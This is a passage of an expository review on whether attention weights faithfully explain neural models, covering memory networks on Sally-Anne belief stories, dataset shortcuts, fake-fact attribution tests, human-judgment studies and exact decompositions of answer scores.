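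They explained this by treating each question as a problem of sorting stories. To answer the second-order question, a network only has to separate true-belief stories, where the answer is the pantry, from the other two types, where it is the fridge. The word "exited" is enough to separate them because it never appears in a true-belief story. To answer the first-order question, the network has to separate false-belief stories from second-order false-belief stories. These two types share five sentences, and both contain "exited".

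Burns and colleagues write that the first-order question has no analogous identifier. No single word serves as one, but Anne leaves in only one of the two story types, which is a usable cue. To use it, the network has to connect the word "exited" with the right person, which is harder than detecting the word. The perfect run on the easy version shows that MemN2N can learn to separate the two types by some means.

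### Do the maps support the conclusion?

Taken at face value, the first-order map explains the failure well. If the network gives the five shared sentences the same weights in both false-belief types and ignores the two extra sentences, the weighted sums are the same, apart from small differences due to the sentences' distance from the question. The network then has to give the same answer to both types, which will be wrong for one of them.

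However, equal averages don't guarantee equal attention in individual stories, and attention could also differ in the slots that the figure leaves out. The explanation would be strongest if the average weight on the two extra sentences were close to zero at every hop.

The map for the second-order question contains less independent evidence than it seems to, because MemN2N's attention to the "exited" sentences and the variation in its attention across story types are nearly the same finding. At the first hop, the query is just the question, so the ratio of the weights on any two sentences shared by all three story types must be nearly the same in every type. A difference between the types can only start with a sentence that some of them lack, such as "Sally exited the kitchen." If that sentence receives weight, it changes the query for the next hop, and the later weights can then differ too.

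A network that did track beliefs would also attend to those sentences, since Sally has a false belief because she left, so the second-order map fits both accounts. The network's answers are better evidence against belief tracking. If it could work out what Anne thinks Sally believes, it should also be able to work out what Sally believes. Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019), in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, a report on the workshop where the study appeared, discuss the study with other diagnostic datasets rather than with the work on attention, which seems reasonable.

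The accuracies that Nematzadeh and colleagues report also fit poorly with the sorting account. Under that account, the network should easily recognise true-belief stories when it answers the second-order question, because they lack the word "exited". Yet their best network answered this question correctly for only 42.9% of those stories. Burns and colleagues may have mapped a different network that did better, but we can't tell without its accuracies. We also don't know how many wrong answers went into each averaged map.

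Burns and colleagues didn't test whether the network's answer depended on its attention to "exited". They could have set that attention weight to zero, or deleted the sentence containing the word, to see whether the answer changed from the fridge to the pantry (a later section covers experiments like this). They could also have written stories in which Sally leaves after watching Anne move the milk. A network that tracks beliefs would answer that Anne expects Sally to look in the pantry, while one that relies on the word "exited" would answer the fridge.

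### The experiment with altered labels

Burns and colleagues tested their account in another way, by changing some correct answers to incorrect ones and training new networks on the altered data. If the two false-belief types are hard to separate, a first-order question that no longer requires separating them should become easy. As predicted, the new networks' answers to all the first-order questions matched the altered labels.

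The two papers describe the change differently, however. Burns and colleagues write that they changed the answer for false-belief stories to the milk's second location. Nematzadeh and colleagues write that they made the answers the same for both false-belief types "(and also the second-order question)". This is ambiguous, but the most natural reading is that the first-order answers now matched the second-order ones. The two versions would then be:

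| First-order answers | True belief | False belief | Second-order false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | pantry | fridge | pantry |
| Altered, according to Burns and colleagues | pantry | pantry | pantry |
| Altered, according to the likely reading of Nematzadeh and colleagues | pantry | fridge | fridge |

In the version that Burns and colleagues describe, the answer is always the milk's final location, so the first-order question has the same answers as the reality question. MemN2N could already answer the reality question, so its success here is unsurprising. The success does show that the wording "Where will Sally look for the milk?" was not the obstacle. But it can't show that the network sorts stories, because every story calls for the final location, and nearly any account of the original failure would predict this success.

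The other version is a better test because the network still has to separate true-belief stories from the other two types. Success would show that it can also do this for a first-order question. Nematzadeh and colleagues conclude that MemN2N can learn to tell two story types apart, but not three. That conclusion makes sense only if the altered question still requires some distinction. Success on this version would also be evidence against belief tracking, because the network would have learned a false account of where Sally looks more easily than the true one.

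The papers may describe two separate experiments. Nematzadeh and colleagues discuss theirs with the results on the easy version and report a median accuracy over runs of close to 100%. Burns and colleagues say only that they altered "the ToM dataset". Their conclusion that a network can't learn all three types also describes the typical run, since the best run did learn them.

Neither version tests whether the two false-belief types are hard to separate in general. Of the four original questions, only the first-order one requires separating them, so the evidence for this difficulty comes from a single pattern of answers. Researchers could test another pattern, such as fridge for the true-belief and false-belief stories and pantry for the second-order false-belief ones. If the sorting account is right, this pattern should also be hard for networks to learn. If they learned it easily, the difficulty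 with the first-order question would have another cause. Neither paper reports what the networks trained on altered labels attended to, so we don't know whether their maps changed along with their answers.

### Shortcuts in the belief datasets

The word "exited" could be so informative because the stories followed fixed templates. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* (Le, Boureau and Nickel, 2019) introduced a successor, ToMi, whose stories vary enough that a rule based only on that word no longer works. In its simplest stories, Sally leaves and Anne moves the object in random order, so Sally often sees the move before she leaves. A third character may enter and leave, and some sentences are irrelevant remarks about who likes or hates an object. The story generator tracks each character's beliefs and produces equal numbers of the three story types.

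Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, found that models could still learn ToMi's patterns without learning much about beliefs. They trained a version of GPT-3 on ToMi until it answered 98.5% of the questions correctly, then changed the structure of the stories without adding any new kinds of event. Its accuracy fell to 51% when they joined two false-belief stories, and to 32% when the object moved several times among four containers. A model designed for theory-of-mind questions also did much worse on both.

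Some of ToMi's answers are also questionable. In one story, Ethan sees an object in a basket in the front yard and goes to the kitchen, and then Oliver moves the object to another container. ToMi's answer is that Ethan thinks the object is still in the basket. Sclar and colleagues showed the story to 20 people. When the object was a hat and the new container was a box, 80% agreed with that answer. When the object was an apple and the new container was a pantry, only 20% did, probably because people assume that a pantry is in the kitchen, where Ethan could see Oliver put the apple away. Some of ToMi's second-order questions also have the wrong answer marked as correct, which Sclar and colleagues fixed in their version.

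Current language models usually pass short Sally-Anne stories, though *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) notes that they still do worse than people on harder tests. They may pass the short stories partly because the plot is familiar. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025) reports that GPT-4 and R1 got perfect scores on stories that followed the Sally-Anne plot exactly but did much worse on random stories of the same length.

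Shortcuts are common in newer datasets too. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, checked eight theory-of-mind datasets and found serious shortcuts in four, including ToMi. Choosing the last container when a ToMi question contains "really" or "now", and the first when it contains "beginning", is enough for 75% accuracy. Those words mark the control questions, which don't ask about beliefs, so the result mainly shows that a model can get a high overall score without learning anything about beliefs.

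Their findings on Hi-ToM, a dataset with up to four levels of belief about belief, are closer to the case of Burns and colleagues. The shortcut again depends on someone leaving. For a question such as "Where does Nathan think that Emma thinks the beans are?", the rule is to answer with the place where the beans were when Nathan left. This rule correctly answers 95% of all the questions and 99% of those with three or four levels. A model that Zhong and colleagues trained on Hi-ToM also scored higher on questions with three or four levels (over 95%) than on those with one or two (89.5%).

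## Does attention point to the facts behind an answer, and does it help people judge a model?

Burns and colleagues used averaged maps to infer which sentences a memory network relied on, but they never removed those sentences to see whether the answers changed. In *Interpretable Question Answering on Knowledge Bases and Text*, Alona Sydorova, Nina Poerner and Benjamin Roth tested another memory network more directly by planting irrelevant facts in its memory. A planted fact had the highest attention weight for 20% to 31% of the questions that the network still answered correctly, depending on the hop.

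### The fake-fact test

The network, TextKBQA, fills in blanks in sentences such as "Chicago is the third most populous city in ___", using a database of facts and a collection of sentences from the web. Each memory slot holds one fact, stored as a key and a value. For a database fact, the key combines the subject and the relation, and the value is the object. The network uses keys for matching and values for content, so they do the jobs of mᵢ and cᵢ in MemN2N. The query after hop *t* is

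qₜ = Wₜ(qₜ₋₁ + Wₚ Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ)

Here kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of fact *i*, pᵢ is the fact's attention weight (the softmax of qₜ₋₁·kᵢ), and Wₜ and Wₚ are learned matrices. After three hops, the network picks the entity that best matches the final result.

To make fake facts for a question, the researchers took the facts belonging to another question and swapped in the first question's subjects. For "Walt Disney himself was the original voice of ___", this produced "eBay is the largest marketplace in the Disney." They then ran the network on the fake facts alone. If it still gave the right answer, they threw the set away and drew another. Finally, they mixed the real and fake facts and kept the 2,661 of 9,309 test questions that the network answered correctly.

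Sydorova and colleagues compared attention with two methods that change the input. LIME runs the network on 1,000 random selections of about half the facts, fits a linear formula, and takes each fact's coefficient as its relevance. Deletion removes one fact at a time and measures how far the answer's score falls. A method scored a hit when the fact it ranked highest was real.

| Method | Share of hits | Rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfect is 1 |
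|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.55 | 0 |
| Attention at hop 1 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Attention averaged over hops | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Attention at hop 3 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| LIME | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Deletion | 0.97 | 0.92 |

Attention carries information about which facts matter, since it beats chance at every hop tested. But the test is easy, because any real fact counts as a hit, even one with no bearing on the answer. A fact naming the director of a Disney film would have counted as a hit for the question about Disney's voice.

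### Why did the last hop do best?

Sydorova and colleagues suspect that the last hop matters most for choosing the answer. The equation gives this some support, because what the network reads at hop 3 passes through only one of the matrices Wₜ before the answer, while what it reads at hop 1 passes through all three and mixes with two later readings. But those matrices could strengthen the first reading rather than weaken it, so the equation alone doesn't show that the last hop matters most.

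The design of the fake facts probably also contributed. At hop 1 the query is only the question, and every fake fact contains an entity from the question. If the first hop mostly matches names, it could easily select a fake fact. By hop 3 the query also contains what the network has retrieved, which may help it distinguish facts about Disney the film-maker from sentences that merely have "Disney" pasted in.

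Hop 1's misses can't be explained as clues gathered for later hops, as in the milk story, because a real clue would have counted as a hit. The network also can't follow long chains of facts, since its memory contains only facts that share an entity with the question. The last hop's advantage might therefore not carry over to bAbI stories, where the second fact often concerns someone the question doesn't mention.

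The last hop's lead over the average is also small (35 questions) and not statistically significant (p = 0.06). Hop 2 has no score of its own.

### Is the test biased towards deletion?

The researchers define the facts that matter as the ones the network fails without. Deletion also measures the effect of removing facts, so the test favors it over attention to some extent.

The test isn't circular, though, because it removes all the real facts together, while deletion removes facts one at a time, which can give a different result. One of the study's examples is "And Jacob came into ___", for which the memory includes both "So Jacob went down to Egypt" and "Then Jacob went into Egypt". Removing either one leaves the other, so deletion could rate both as unimportant even if the network needs one of them. Deletion still scored 0.97, perhaps because it only had to find one real fact whose removal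 did more damage than removing any fake one.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on language models in *ContextCite*. They scored each method by removing the sentences it ranked highest and measuring how far the probability of the model's response fell. When they removed only one sentence, the comparison was circular, because deletion had already tried removing each sentence and so was the best possible method by definition.

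Removing facts is the right kind of test for whether attention reveals which facts the model causally uses, and attention's lower score is a fair result. The 0.97 is weaker evidence that deletion gives good explanations more broadly. The fake facts are also unlike any sentences in the training data, and attention might do better on ordinary memories.

The *ContextCite* results suggest that whether attention points to the facts behind an answer depends on the model. The researchers averaged attention over all the heads of two small language models and tested it on two question-answering datasets and one of news summaries. For Llama-3-8B, attention did nearly as well as a method that, much like LIME, fits a linear formula to the effects of randomly removing parts of the context. It did poorly for Phi-3-mini, so someone who had checked attention only on Llama-3-8B would have trusted it too much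 on Phi-3-mini.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, got better results by treating the heads separately. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, one head attended to the three distances he had kicked, while others attended to seemingly unrelated parts of the match report. The researchers learned a coefficient for each head from 2,000 examples, with 32 random removals per example. On new examples, the weighted attention predicted the effects of removals about as well as methods that carry out many removals for every example, even for the model whose plain average did badly. Attention weights can therefore contain good information about which parts of the input affect the answer, but learning to read them in this case took 64,000 runs of the model on altered inputs.

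### Which hop finds the answer?

The fake-fact test scores each hop's attention but doesn't show when the network reaches its answer. *Separating Answers from Queries for Neural Reading Comprehension* (Weissenborn, 2016) examines this in a four-hop model that fills in a name missing from a summary of a CNN news article. Each memory slot represents one occurrence of a candidate name in the article. The model matches the question against the text around the name and retrieves the name itself. It keeps the query and the answer it is building in separate vectors.

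In 64% of 1,000 sampled examples, the model retrieved the correct answer at the first hop and kept it to the end. Weissenborn also reports that later hops corrected a wrong first answer in 8.4% of cases and changed a right one to a wrong one in 2.7%, but doesn't state what these are percentages of. They are almost certainly percentages of the same 1,000 examples, because the accuracies they imply are close to those measured on the whole test set. They imply that 66.7% of answers were correct after one hop (64 + 2.7), against a measured 67.0% when the model stops there, and 72.4% after four hops (64 + 8.4), against a measured 73.7%.

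Later hops corrected about three times as many answers as they spoiled, but the model already had about 88% of its final correct answers after the first hop. For those answers, an attention map of four hops includes three later hops that did not change the answer. These hops may have made the model more confident, but it would be wrong to say that each one supplied the next step of the reasoning.

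These figures are also better evidence about hops than the error rates of the separately trained MemN2N networks, because Weissenborn trained one network with four hops and then ran it with different numbers of hops. Accuracy on CNN rose from 67.0% with one hop to 72.0% with two and 73.3% with three, then stayed between 73.2% and 73.8% up to seven. On passages from children's books, it rose from 60.4% with one hop to 70.0% with three and peaked at 71.2% with five, one more than in training.

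In this model, the weights were most concentrated at the first hop and spread over more positions at each later hop. In TextKBQA, the last hop best indicated the relevant facts. There seems to be no general rule about which row of an attention map to trust.

In a more troubling example from the children's books, the model attended strongly to several wrong words over four hops and never to the correct one, yet it still answered correctly. Weissenborn guessed that the answer came from the question itself, since the model can pass the question directly into the answer vector. Blocking that route changed the answer to "people", which fitted the attention weights, so the attention map had not shown the route that decided the original answer. MemN2N has a similar route, because its final sum includes the question vector (see the next section).

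### Can people pick the better model?

Even if attention identifies the facts behind an answer imperfectly, it might still help people judge a model. To test this, Sydorova and colleagues trained a worse version of TextKBQA, with an F1 score (a measure of how accurate and complete its answers are) of 23 out of 100, compared with 40 for the original. They showed people a question, an answer that both versions had given, and two lists of facts, one from each version. Each list contained the five facts that one method (attention averaged over hops, LIME or deletion) had ranked highest. Twenty-five computer science students, researchers and IT professionals made 600 comparisons, 200 for each method, and chose which list explained the answer better.

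A firm vote for the better model counted as 1, a weaker vote for it as 0.75, "difficult to say" as 0.5, a weaker vote for the worse model as 0.25, and a firm vote for the worse model as 0. An average below 0.5 means that people favoured the worse model.

| Method | Votes for the better model | Difficult to say | Votes for the worse model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, averaged over hops | 19.5% | 31.0% | 49.5% | 0.386 |
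| LIME | 23.5% | 47.5% | 29.0% | 0.476 |
| Deletion | 16.5% | 73.0% | 10.5% | 0.524 |

Attention did significantly worse than the other two and led people to favour the worse model. The researchers don't explain why. One possibility is that the better model's lists contained more database entries, since it was trained first on the database alone and the worse model was not. Several people complained that these entries were hard to read, so they may have voted for the model whose facts were easier to read.

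Deletion won mostly because of ties, since the two lists were identical in 120 of its 200 comparisons. Only 54 votes went to either model, 33 to the better and 21 to the worse, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight. The difference between deletion and LIME wasn't significant either (p = 0.07). The three methods ranked in the same order in both experiments, which Sydorova and colleagues take as support for the fake-fact test. This support is weak, because two rankings of three methods would match by chance one time in six.

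Such votes are also a flawed way to judge explanations. Both models gave the same answer, which was sometimes wrong, and the better model's reason for it may have been worse. Voters would then have rightly rejected an accurate report of that reason.

Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* by asking 280 online workers to predict what a model would do. The workers saw images with questions such as "Is it raining?" and guessed either whether the model would answer correctly or what it would answer. Some workers also saw the model's attention over the image and the question, and others saw different explanations or none.

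None of the explanations made a significant difference to workers' predictions, but feedback during practice did. Workers who saw the model's actual response after each of 50 practice images later predicted its failures with about 76% accuracy, compared with 63% for those who got no feedback. Their success at guessing its exact answer rose from 21% to 51%. Because the workers were divided among two tasks and many conditions, the study could have missed a small benefit from attention maps, but not one as large as the benefit of feedback. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations.

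In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) tested explanations of a bird classifier that has no attention weights, so their evidence bears less on attention weights than the title suggests. They use "attention" to mean any heat map of important image regions, including those made by LIME. They divided 180 people into nine groups and showed eight of the groups a different kind of explanation each. People who saw heat maps judged when to trust the classifier no better than people who saw no explanation. Two other kinds of explanation did help, one that names the concepts behind a decision (such as stripes for a zebra) and one that shows what change to the image would have led to a different decision. People rated these two above 7 out of 9 for usefulness, and the heat maps at about 2 or lower. The study is a good reason to doubt heat maps as a format for explanations, whatever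 method produces them.

*A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020) found that explanations helped people predict a system's mistakes. However, the improvement was on questions that the system got wrong. People who had merely become more sceptical of the system would also do better on those questions, but worse on the questions it got right.

### Looking where people look

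Some researchers instead compare a model's attention maps with human attention. For *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues showed people a blurred image and asked them to sharpen the parts needed to answer a question. They scored how similarly two maps ranked the image's regions, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no relation. Two people's maps scored 0.62 on average. A model with two attention layers, much like two hops, scored 0.25 against people's maps, about the same as the best model. Controlling for centre bias lowered the scores to 0.04 for the two-layer model and 0.11 for the best model.

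The human maps are an odd standard because the people who made them already knew the answer. They were told to sharpen as little of the image as possible while still letting someone else answer, so the maps show what people think would justify an answer, which may differ from what they would look at to find it. Other people answered almost as well from the partly sharpened images as from the originals, getting 78.7% of questions right against 80.0%. Where people look also depends on whether they see the image or the question first. In examples from *HumanVQA* (2026), people who saw the image first looked all over it, while those who saw the question first concentrated on the relevant parts.

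High agreement with human attention can also mean very little. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) compared the attention of four image-captioning models with the gaze of 49 people. The two models that matched best reached 81–89% of the agreement between people, yet they spread their attention almost evenly over about 195 of the 196 image patches, while people's gaze covered the equivalent of 18 to 26. A rank correlation ignores the size of differences, so it treats two patches with weights of 0.0052 and 0.0050 the same as two with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Das and colleagues also chose a rank correlation, because it ignores how sharp or diffuse a map is.

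Even a perfect match with human explanations would only make a map plausible. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022) describes correlation with human explanations as a way to measure plausibility, and Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness applies here too. For example, when asked the colour of a drink can, the model that Chandrasekaran and colleagues studied may just name the main colour of the scene. A map centred on the can would then match where people look but misdescribe the model, because a faithful map would cover most of the image.

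Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, found cases like this by changing the image. They searched for the regions that most lowered the probability of a model's answer when blurred and best restored it when shown alone. They then sorted 100 examples by whether the answer was right and whether the regions made sense to a person. The model Cambrian was good at counting objects but often relied on regions that made no sense to people. If the search correctly identified the regions Cambrian used, a map that made more sense to people would have described its counting less accurately.

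## Why can a heavily attended sentence have little effect on the answer?

An attention weight sets how much of a sentence goes into a weighted sum. The sentence's effect on the answer also depends on which answers its content supports. MemN2N is simple enough that we can see exactly how the weight and the content combine.

### The answer score as a sum

Write pᵢ(k) for the weight of sentence *i* at hop *k*, cᵢ(k) for its content vector at that hop, and u(1) for the question vector. The final query is the question vector plus the results of all the hops, and the network multiplies it by the matrix W, which has one row, Wₐ, for each possible answer *a*. Before the last softmax, the score of answer *a* is therefore

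score(a) = Wₐ·u(1) + Σₖ Σᵢ pᵢ(k) Wₐ·cᵢ(k)

This decomposition is exact. The first term comes from the question alone. Every other term is the direct contribution of one sentence at one hop, which is its weight times its content effect, Wₐ·cᵢ(k). An attention map shows the weights but not the content effects.

The last softmax depends only on differences between scores. Replacing Wₐ with Wₐ − W_b in the formula gives the margin by which the score of the answer, *a*, exceeds that of its closest rival, *b*. A sentence that raises both scores equally adds nothing to this margin. "John took the milk there" names no room, so even with a weight of 1.00 at the second hop, it may add almost nothing directly to the margin of "hallway" over "bathroom".

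The formula applies to the version of MemN2N used for most of the bAbI experiments, in which Wₐ is also the answer word's content vector at the last hop and the factors that encode word order are never negative. The word "hallway" in a sentence read at the last hop therefore always raises the score of the answer "hallway", though the sentence's other words may lower it.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues also trained a version that uses the same vectors at every hop and multiplies the query by a learned matrix H before adding each result, so that u(k+1) = H u(k) + o(k). After three hops, the score is

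score(a) = Wₐ·[H³u(1) + H²o(1) + H o(2) + o(3)]

where H² means applying H twice. The direct contribution of sentence *i* is now pᵢ(1) Wₐ·H²cᵢ at the first hop, pᵢ(2) Wₐ·Hcᵢ at the second and pᵢ(3) Wₐ·cᵢ at the third. If H simply halved every number, a weight of 1.00 at the first hop would count for as much as a weight of 0.25 at the third. A less simple H could make the same sentence favour "hallway" at one hop and count against it at another.

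The sum is no longer exact if the network applies a non-linear function between hops. In their larger network for 10,000 training questions per task, Sukhbaatar and colleagues set every negative number in the query to zero after each hop. Suppose one entry of the query is −2, and two sentences add 1.5 and 1 to it. Together they bring it to 0.5, but either one alone would leave it negative and the network would reset it to zero, so there is no single correct way to divide the 0.5 between them. The language models behind the Penn Treebank and Text8 maps did the same to half of the query's entries, so the sum isn't exact for those maps either.

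Choi, Bahadori and colleagues used a similar sum in *RETAIN* (2016), soon after MemN2N. Their model predicted heart failure from patients' past visits to the doctor, using one set of attention weights for whole visits and another for the separate entries of each visit's vector. They noted that the visit weights show which visit influenced a prediction but not why. By holding both sets of weights fixed, they split each prediction into contributions from single diagnoses, drugs and procedures. A sentence's content effect in MemN2N can likewise be split into an effect for each word and one for the position, because its content vector is a sum over its words plus a vector for its position.

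### Three sentences and one hop

A sentence's attention weight can differ greatly from its contribution to the answer. Suppose a one-hop network reads three sentences, and the question alone favours neither of the two leading answers.

| | Weight | Content effect on the margin | Direct contribution | Margin if the sentence is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 1.67 |
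| Sentence 2 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.60 | −0.04 |
| Sentence 3 | 0.1 | −1 | −0.10 | 0.74 |

The contributions add up to a margin of 0.57, so the network gives the first answer. Most of its attention is on sentence 1, but nearly all of the margin comes from sentence 2.

The last column assumes that the softmax rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1. Without sentence 1, the weights of the other two become 0.67 and 0.33, and the margin rises to 1.67. Without sentence 2, the weights are 0.875 and 0.125, and the margin falls just below zero, so the answer flips. The network's answer therefore depends on sentence 2, which has a weight of 0.2, and the network would be more confident without sentence 1, which it attended to most.

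It may seem odd that removing sentence 1 raises the margin, since its direct contribution is positive. Setting its weight to zero and leaving the other weights alone would lower the margin from 0.57 to 0.50. Removing it properly also frees 0.7 of the attention, most of which goes to sentence 2. If M is the part of the margin that comes from memory and eᵢ is a sentence's content effect, removing sentence *i* changes the margin by

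pᵢ(M − eᵢ) / (1 − pᵢ)

In a one-hop network, removing a sentence hurts the answer only if the sentence's content effect is above the weighted average, M. If its effect equals M, removing it changes nothing, whatever its weight below 1.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* distinguishes a model's sensitivity to an input from the input's saliency. Sensitivity is how much the output would change if the input changed, and saliency is the input's actual effect on a particular prediction. Here, the content effect is the sensitivity and the direct contribution is the saliency. Sentence 2 has a content effect of 3 but contributes only 0.60 because the network gave it little weight.

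### Direct and routing effects

The exact sum treats every weight as fixed, so it leaves out how a sentence read in one hop changes the weights in later hops. In the milk story, "John moved to the hallway" would probably account for nearly the whole answer in the sum, and "John took the milk there" for almost none of it. But without the milk sentence, the third hop might not have attended to the sentence about John's move. A sentence has a direct effect through its own terms in the sum, and a routing effect by changing which sentences the later hops attend to.

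With invented numbers, suppose only two sentences compete for attention at the third hop. John's move to the hallway has a content effect of 4 on the margin between "hallway" and "bathroom", and Sandra's return to the bathroom has an effect of −4. If the earlier hops have put John into the query, the match scores are 5 and 1, which give weights of 0.98 and 0.02 and a margin of 3.86. If the query contains nothing about John, both scores are 1, the weights are equal, and the margin is zero. The milk sentence can therefore account for the entire margin by putting John into the query, even if it contributes nothing directly.

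The match scores can be broken down in the same way as the answer score. At the third hop, the match between the query and sentence *j* is

u(3)·mⱼ(3) = u(1)·mⱼ(3) + Σₖ Σᵢ pᵢ(k) cᵢ(k)·mⱼ(3)

where *k* runs over the first two hops. One term of this sum is the amount by which the milk sentence, read at the second hop, raised the score of the hallway sentence. In the usual version of MemN2N, the content vectors of one hop are also the matching vectors of the next, so two sentences that both contain "John" have a good reason to match.

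This sharing of vectors also gives the sentence that was just read an advantage at the next hop, because its vector is now part of the query and matches itself. Yet the weight on the milk sentence fell from 1.00 at the second hop to 0.00 at the third. Either the rest of the query outweighed this advantage or the hallway sentence had a much longer vector, but which one happened can't be determined from the printed weights.

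Researchers who trace how current models work often hold the attention weights fixed to keep the calculations manageable, and trace only the content that passes through them. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) does this for language models. *DifFRACT* (2026) does it for an image generator, and notes that the result explains where information flows but not why the model attends where it does.

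For some prompts, an analysis that holds attention fixed leaves out the main step. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Such an analysis shows only that the model wrote "Sally" because it attended to "Sally". The researchers split the match scores into parts and found that the relevant attention heads matched partly on a feature for names of aunts and uncles. When they removed that feature of "Sally" from the matching step alone, leaving the content path unchanged, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead.

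Splitting the match scores still doesn't fully explain the weights. Kamath and colleagues point out that each weight depends on how a sentence's score compares with the others, so a sentence can get the most weight because its own score is high or because something has lowered the other scores.

A large contribution does not prove causal use either, even if the method follows both routes. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, pass credit for a language model's output back through the content and through both sides of the match. They tested this on short texts that mention two people, such as Alice and Bob, and break off just as Bob hands something over, so the next word should be "Alice". Their method recovered each of three connections that earlier interventions had established in at least 95% of cases. However, parts of the model's first layer received high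 credit on every prompt, including control prompts without the task. On the control prompts, the established components lost much of their credit, while the first layer's stayed about the same. Someone studying a memory network could make a similar comparison by calculating the contributions for the milk story and for a story in which nobody picks up the milk.

### The question can decide the answer

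MemN2N's answer score includes the question vector directly, and sometimes this term alone decides the answer. A hop's weights are never negative and add up to 1, so its total contribution to the margin lies between the smallest and largest content effects. Suppose the question term favours "no" over "yes" by 4, and every content effect is between −1 and 1. Three hops can shift the margin by at most 3, so the network will answer "no" whatever it attends to, even if the attention map looks like careful reasoning.

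Networks can often answer some bAbI questions from the question alone, so a sentence they attend to heavily may have little effect on the answer. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, trained three-hop memory networks on scrambled stories, which left only the question informative. On task 18, about the sizes of objects, these networks got 91% of the answers right, compared with 93% for networks with intact stories. On task 20, about people's motives, they got 70%, compared with 100%. On tasks 1 and 2, which ask where a person or object is, they got only 18% and 17%, so the question alone can't explain success on those tasks.

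They also tried the reverse, pairing each story and its answer with a random question. On task 2, accuracy was still 86%, compared with 100% for the intact data. This casts doubt on the chain of reasoning in the milk map, which starts from the word "milk" in the question. Evidently most task 2 stories contain enough clues to guess the answer without knowing which object the question is about.

These results show what a network can learn from incomplete data, but a network trained on intact examples may still use both the story and the question. Measuring how much the question contributes to a given answer therefore requires calculating Wₐ·u(1) for that network or changing the question. The calculation misses the question's routing effect, which can be large because the question also influences where the first hop attends.

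### Another sentence can take its place

*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) uses a two-sentence bAbI story as an illustration: "Sandra went to the garden. Daniel went to the garden." The question is where Sandra is. Suppose a one-hop network gives these sentences weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and each has a content effect of 3 in favour of "garden". The margin is 3. Deleting the sentence about Sandra moves all the weight to the one about Daniel, and the margin is still 3.

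The heavily attended sentence supplied most of the margin, so the attention map is right about the sum. It is wrong only if someone reads it as a list of the sentences the network needed. Deleting one sentence at a time would rate both sentences as unimportant, as it could with the two sentences about Jacob going to Egypt.

Duplicate facts affect MemN2N as much as any other model, and its hops can also duplicate each other. In the milk story, the first two hops both read "John took the milk there". Preventing the first hop from reading that sentence might barely change the answer if the second hop still reads it. Kamath and colleagues suspect something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where they had to alter between 3% and 10% of the attention heads to change the answer about Aunt Sally. When they stopped the remaining heads from adjusting their attention, altering fewer than half as many heads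 was enough to change it.

### A hop may have nothing to find

MemN2N always makes the same number of hops, and the attention weights in each hop must add up to 1. Suppose five sentences all match the query badly, four with a score of −10 and one with a score of −7. The softmax gives the last one a weight of 0.83, so it stands out on the attention map even though it is only the least bad match.

The network can't skip a hop, so it has to learn to make an unneeded one harmless. It could read the same sentence again, or put the weight on a slot whose content favours no answer. A blank slot would suit this purpose, because it can take a high weight and add very little to the answer. Sukhbaatar and colleagues added empty memories to the training stories at random, equal to 10% of the story, so that the network would rely less on exact positions. Transformers often put weight on uninformative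 words in a similar way, as a later section describes.

*Gated End-to-End Memory Networks* (Liu and Perez, 2016) adds a gate that controls how much each hop changes the query. The model computes the gate, g, from the current query, with one number between 0 and 1 for each entry of the query vector. The next query is g times the hop's output plus (1 − g) times the old query. If g is 0.02 everywhere, a sentence with an attention weight of 1.00 adds only 2% of its content to the next query, yet that hop's attention map is the same as it would be if g were 1.

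The gates also shrink the contributions of earlier hops. If every gate is 0.5, the final query contains half of the third hop's result, a quarter of the second's and an eighth of the first's. The direct contribution of each weight in this model is the weight multiplied by its hop's gate and by (1 − g) for every later hop.

Gating raised mean accuracy on the bAbI tasks only slightly, from 86.1% to 87.3% with 1,000 training questions per task. But on task 5, where one sentence usually holds the answer and extra hops had made MemN2N slightly worse, it raised accuracy from 86.6% to 99.0%. This is consistent with unneeded hops normally interfering with the answer, but we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the gates were closing on those hops.

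### The encoder may have mixed the words

All the problems so far apply to a network that stores each sentence separately. Many other models first run the text through an encoder that reads it in context, such as an LSTM (a common recurrent network), then attend to the encoder's internal states, one for each word or punctuation mark. The state at the full stop after "Sandra went to the garden" may hold information about Sandra, the garden or both, so a high weight on the full stop doesn't mean that the punctuation mattered. In the LSTM that Mohankumar and colleagues trained on Yelp reviews, punctuation received 28.6% of the attention but made up only 11.0% of the text.

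Mixing also makes the states more alike, so the weights matter less. For example, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on the states (10, 1) and (10, −1) give (10, 0.8), and swapping the weights gives (10, −0.8). If the answer depends mainly on the first number, the swap barely changes it.

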